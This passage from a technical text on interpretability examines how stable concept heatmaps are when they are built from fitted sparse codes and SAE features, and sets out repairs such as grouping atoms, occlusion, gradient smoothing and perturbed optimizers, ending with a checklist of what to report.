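The inner problem multiplies the network's curvature by the entries of g but adds none of its own. With atoms 0.1 radian apart, g has length 10. A second heatmap, for the activation's dot product with the atom, dᵢ · a, can serve as a control because it sends a vector of length 1 back through the same network. The network is the likely cause of instability if small changes to the image disturb both heatmaps about equally, and the inner problem is the likely cause if they disturb only the coefficient's heatmap.

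The network's share of the fragility depends on how it was trained. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, 2026) argue that a large learning rate leads training to networks with less curvature in the input, and they find that such networks have steadier gradient heatmaps. Penalizing the curvature directly also works, but makes training take about four times as long. The benefit often doesn't extend to heatmaps made from a transformer's attention weights.

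Researchers disagree somewhat about what a stability test should hold constant. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) objects to judging a method only by whether small input changes alter its heatmaps, and instead compares inputs that give similar network outputs. For a fitted code, that would mean comparing heatmaps only when the coefficient has hardly changed. This seems a sensible addition, since a heatmap should change when what it explains changes.

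Sometimes the activation has moved so far that the code should change. In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) made small changes to images that led classifiers to mistake, for example, a garbage truck for a banana. The changed images' activations resembled the originals less in deeper layers. In the last layers of two networks, the cosine similarity between the original and changed activations fell to nearly 0.2 under the strongest attacks, so a concept heatmap that stayed the same there would be suspect.

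### SAE codes under small changes to the text

Published tests of how codes respond to small input changes mostly concern SAEs. They compare codes rather than gradients, and can only suggest what a fitted code might do.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 50 variants of a text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. On five SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, only 66% to 73% of the most active features stayed among the most active. None of the individual features they tracked switched on or off, but they had picked the ones with the highest and lowest activations, which are presumably far from the cutoff.

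The underlying activations seem to have kept their broad meaning. When linear classifiers were trained on them, for instance to recognize harmful requests, their miss rates rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, even when the researchers chose the replacement word to do as much damage as possible. But a classifier for one broad topic can't show how far an activation moved, which limits this result as evidence against the SAE.

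A feature's margin above the cutoff predicts whether it stays active when the text is reworded. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and checked whether features active on a text stayed active on its paraphrases. With 128 features kept per input, common features stayed active 96% of the time and rare ones 58%. Paraphrasing deactivated 94.1% of the active features closest to the cutoff, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

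Huang and colleagues trace the loss to the number of features kept. Raising it from 32 to 128 lowered the rare features' score by 14.8 percentage points, while quadrupling the dictionary size made almost no difference. However, in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) found a decline with dictionary size across seven kinds of SAE. The GPT-2 experiment separates the two causes only for TopK, so the cause remains uncertain for the other kinds. Tian and colleagues also found that many features with a clear interpretation often fail to fire on text similar to the text that activates them, and human raters confirmed the similarity. A readable label therefore doesn't guarantee that the feature detects what the label describes.

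Training can reduce the problem in some models. Huang and colleagues added a loss that keeps active features ranked above their closest competitors when the text is paraphrased. On new texts, the score for rare features rose from 46.7% to 55.5% in GPT-2, but the method didn't help in Gemma-2-9B. Forcing a wider gap at the cutoff halved the share of inputs with a very narrow gap, but quadrupled the reconstruction error and made rare features less reliable.

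*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tests a change that adds information. Bolik and colleagues put up to five compatible adjectives before a noun, as in "yellow shovel" for "shovel", and typically 20% to 60% of the SAE features active on the noun switched off. Among the lost features that had been active in earlier layers, about 80% had scores near zero on the noun, not strongly negative ones. Bolik and colleagues take this as evidence that features don't simply add up. Some of the loss may be legitimate, since the adjectives say more about the shovel and the network's activation should change.

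For a fitted code, the equivalent test is to paraphrase the text, solve for the code again, and report both how much of the active set changed and how far the activation moved. Readers need the second number to tell whether the code or the network is unstable.

### What each repair costs and changes

Most repairs replace the original question with an easier one, and the choice of repair depends on whether the easier question still matters to the reader.

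| Repair | Faults it can fix | What the new heatmap describes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute a group of atoms | Near-duplicate atoms | The group's total | Can't separate its members |
| Cover parts of the input and solve again | Wrong derivative, changing active set | The effect of one kind of edit | Depends on what fills the gap |
| Average gradients over noise | Bends, noisy network | The average coefficient nearby | Misses jumps |
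| Perturbed optimizer | Bends and jumps | The average coefficient nearby | Needs many solves |
| Linear projection | Ties, poor conditioning, bends | Similarity to the atom | Ignores the other atoms |
| Encoder | Ties, unfinished solves | The encoder's output | A different code, which may jump |

(The elastic net, which changes the code as well as its gradient, and the derivative of the optimal value, which can't locate a single concept, are two further options.)

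**Groups.** Summing the gradients of several coefficients takes no extra computation and makes the results agree better across refits. When the refit moves the second atom to (0.6, 0.8), the gradient of u₁ at (1.8, 0.6) changes from (1, −1.333) to (1, −0.75), while the gradient of u₁ + u₂ changes only from (1, 0.333) to (1, 0.5). The researcher should choose the groups from the dictionary before looking at any heatmaps, because it is easy to keep merging atoms until the heatmap looks right.

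Occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and solves again, needs no derivative, and Fel and colleagues note that CRAFT supports it. With patches 16 pixels square, a 224 × 224 image takes 196 runs of the network, which serve all 25 concepts, while gradients take 25 backward passes. Because occlusion measures the effect of each edit directly, the result is correct even for large changes, but only for that particular edit. A black patch and a blurred patch can produce different results, and if two patches contain the same evidence, covering either one may change nothing. Solving again also doesn't help with ties or near-duplicate atoms.

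**Averaging over noise.** SmoothGrad, as *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it, averages the gradients at many slightly perturbed inputs. (The paper itself proposes reweighting the gradients along the path of integrated gradients to suppress noise.) For a code that bends, this average is the exact gradient of the average coefficient. At the activation (0.8, 0.6), where the first atom enters, half of the perturbed activations fall on each side, so with a little noise the averaged gradient of u₂ is (0.4, 1.133), halfway between (0, 1.667) and (0.8, 0.6). The noise level becomes part of the attribution's definition. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) guarantees that the certified heatmap stays the same for all input changes up to a certain size, but a heatmap with this guarantee can still come from an arbitrary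 choice of code.

The human study of CRAFT also tested ordinary heatmaps, using a utility score where 1 means no help. On huskies and wolves, plain gradients scored 1.06, SmoothGrad 1.20 and occlusion 1.22. On leaves, plain gradients did as well as SmoothGrad and slightly better than occlusion, and on foxes none of the three helped. These heatmaps explained the predicted class, not a concept, so the results are only indirect evidence about repairing a concept heatmap.

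**Perturbed optimizers.** These also add noise, but they average the solutions instead of the gradients. With random Gaussian vectors z and noise level s, the estimate is the average of

(u₁(a + sz) − u₁(a)) z / s.

The perturbed optimizer's gradient formula doesn't use the derivative of the code, so it also works for codes that jump. For example, the simplest TopK code keeps only the atom with the higher score, and the scores are tied at the activation (1.8, 0.6). With s = 0.1, averaging the gradients of u₁ there gives (0.5, 0), which leaves out the jump. The perturbed optimizer gives about (2.8, −6.8), and halving the noise would nearly double it, because the jump would then happen over a shorter distance.

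The estimate is noisy, and in a layer with 2,048 channels it takes about 200,000 solves to get the gradient to within about 10%. But an NNLS code depends on the activation only through its dot products with the atoms, so the noise added to the activation can be restricted to the span of the atoms. With 25 atoms, this reduces the number to about 2,600 small solves, which is manageable.

**Linear projection.** Mikriukov and colleagues skip the solve for new images and multiply the activation by each concept vector. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, do much the same with concepts that the user defines through example images, and set negative values to zero. Wherever the score is positive, its gradient is the concept vector itself, so the gradient is unique and, for a vector of length 1, never large. But the score no longer accounts for other concepts. At (1.8, 0.6) the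 projection gives both concepts 1.8 instead of 1, and an activation that consists only of the second atom still scores 0.8 for the first. De Santis and colleagues therefore warn against adding up their attributions as if they were parts of the prediction. Projection may well be enough to show where something resembling a wheel is, but it can't show that the wheel atom is needed once the other atoms are accounted for.

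Chaudhry and colleagues point out that the largest singular value of a one-layer encoder's weight matrix limits how steeply the encoder can respond. The encoder therefore can't reproduce the steep parts of a poorly conditioned code, which may be welcome in a heatmap but makes it a worse approximation of the solver. Synthetic tests in *Beyond SAEs* showed that replacing an encoder with a solver doesn't fix a bad dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found the same, although their solver recovered the true concepts almost perfectly when it had the true dictionary.

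### What to report

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey, argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to the mathematical choices behind it. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Their own checklist covers choices such as the baseline for comparison and the meaning of a missing feature. It is for ordinary attributions, since the survey leaves out concept-based methods, so a heatmap that depends on a fitted code needs some further entries:

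1. The inner problem, including its constraints, penalties and the lengths of the atoms.
2. Whether the dictionary was frozen, whether the code is unique, and the rule that picks a code if it isn't.
3. How the software computed the derivative, with any damping or number of unrolled steps.
4. The largest error in the re-solving test, with the directions and step sizes.
5. σ_min and the smallest margin for each input shown, and their typical values over a larger sample.
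6. How often realistic edits changed the active set, and how far off the gradient's predictions were.
7. The number of refits, how well the atoms matched, and how much the matched gradients differed.
8. The change in the network's output when the reconstruction replaces the activation.
9. Any repair, with its settings, such as the noise level or what filled the covered patches.
10. How the author chose the examples.

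For the first concept at the activation (0.9, 0.6), the main entries would fit in a caption: "The code comes from NNLS with two frozen atoms of length 1 and is unique. The gradient, (1, −1.333), is exact and undamped. σ_min is 0.447, and the smallest margin is 0.06. Raising a₂ by 0.01 changed the coefficient as predicted, but raising it by 0.3 changed it by only a quarter of the predicted amount. One refit gave the gradient (1, −0.75)."
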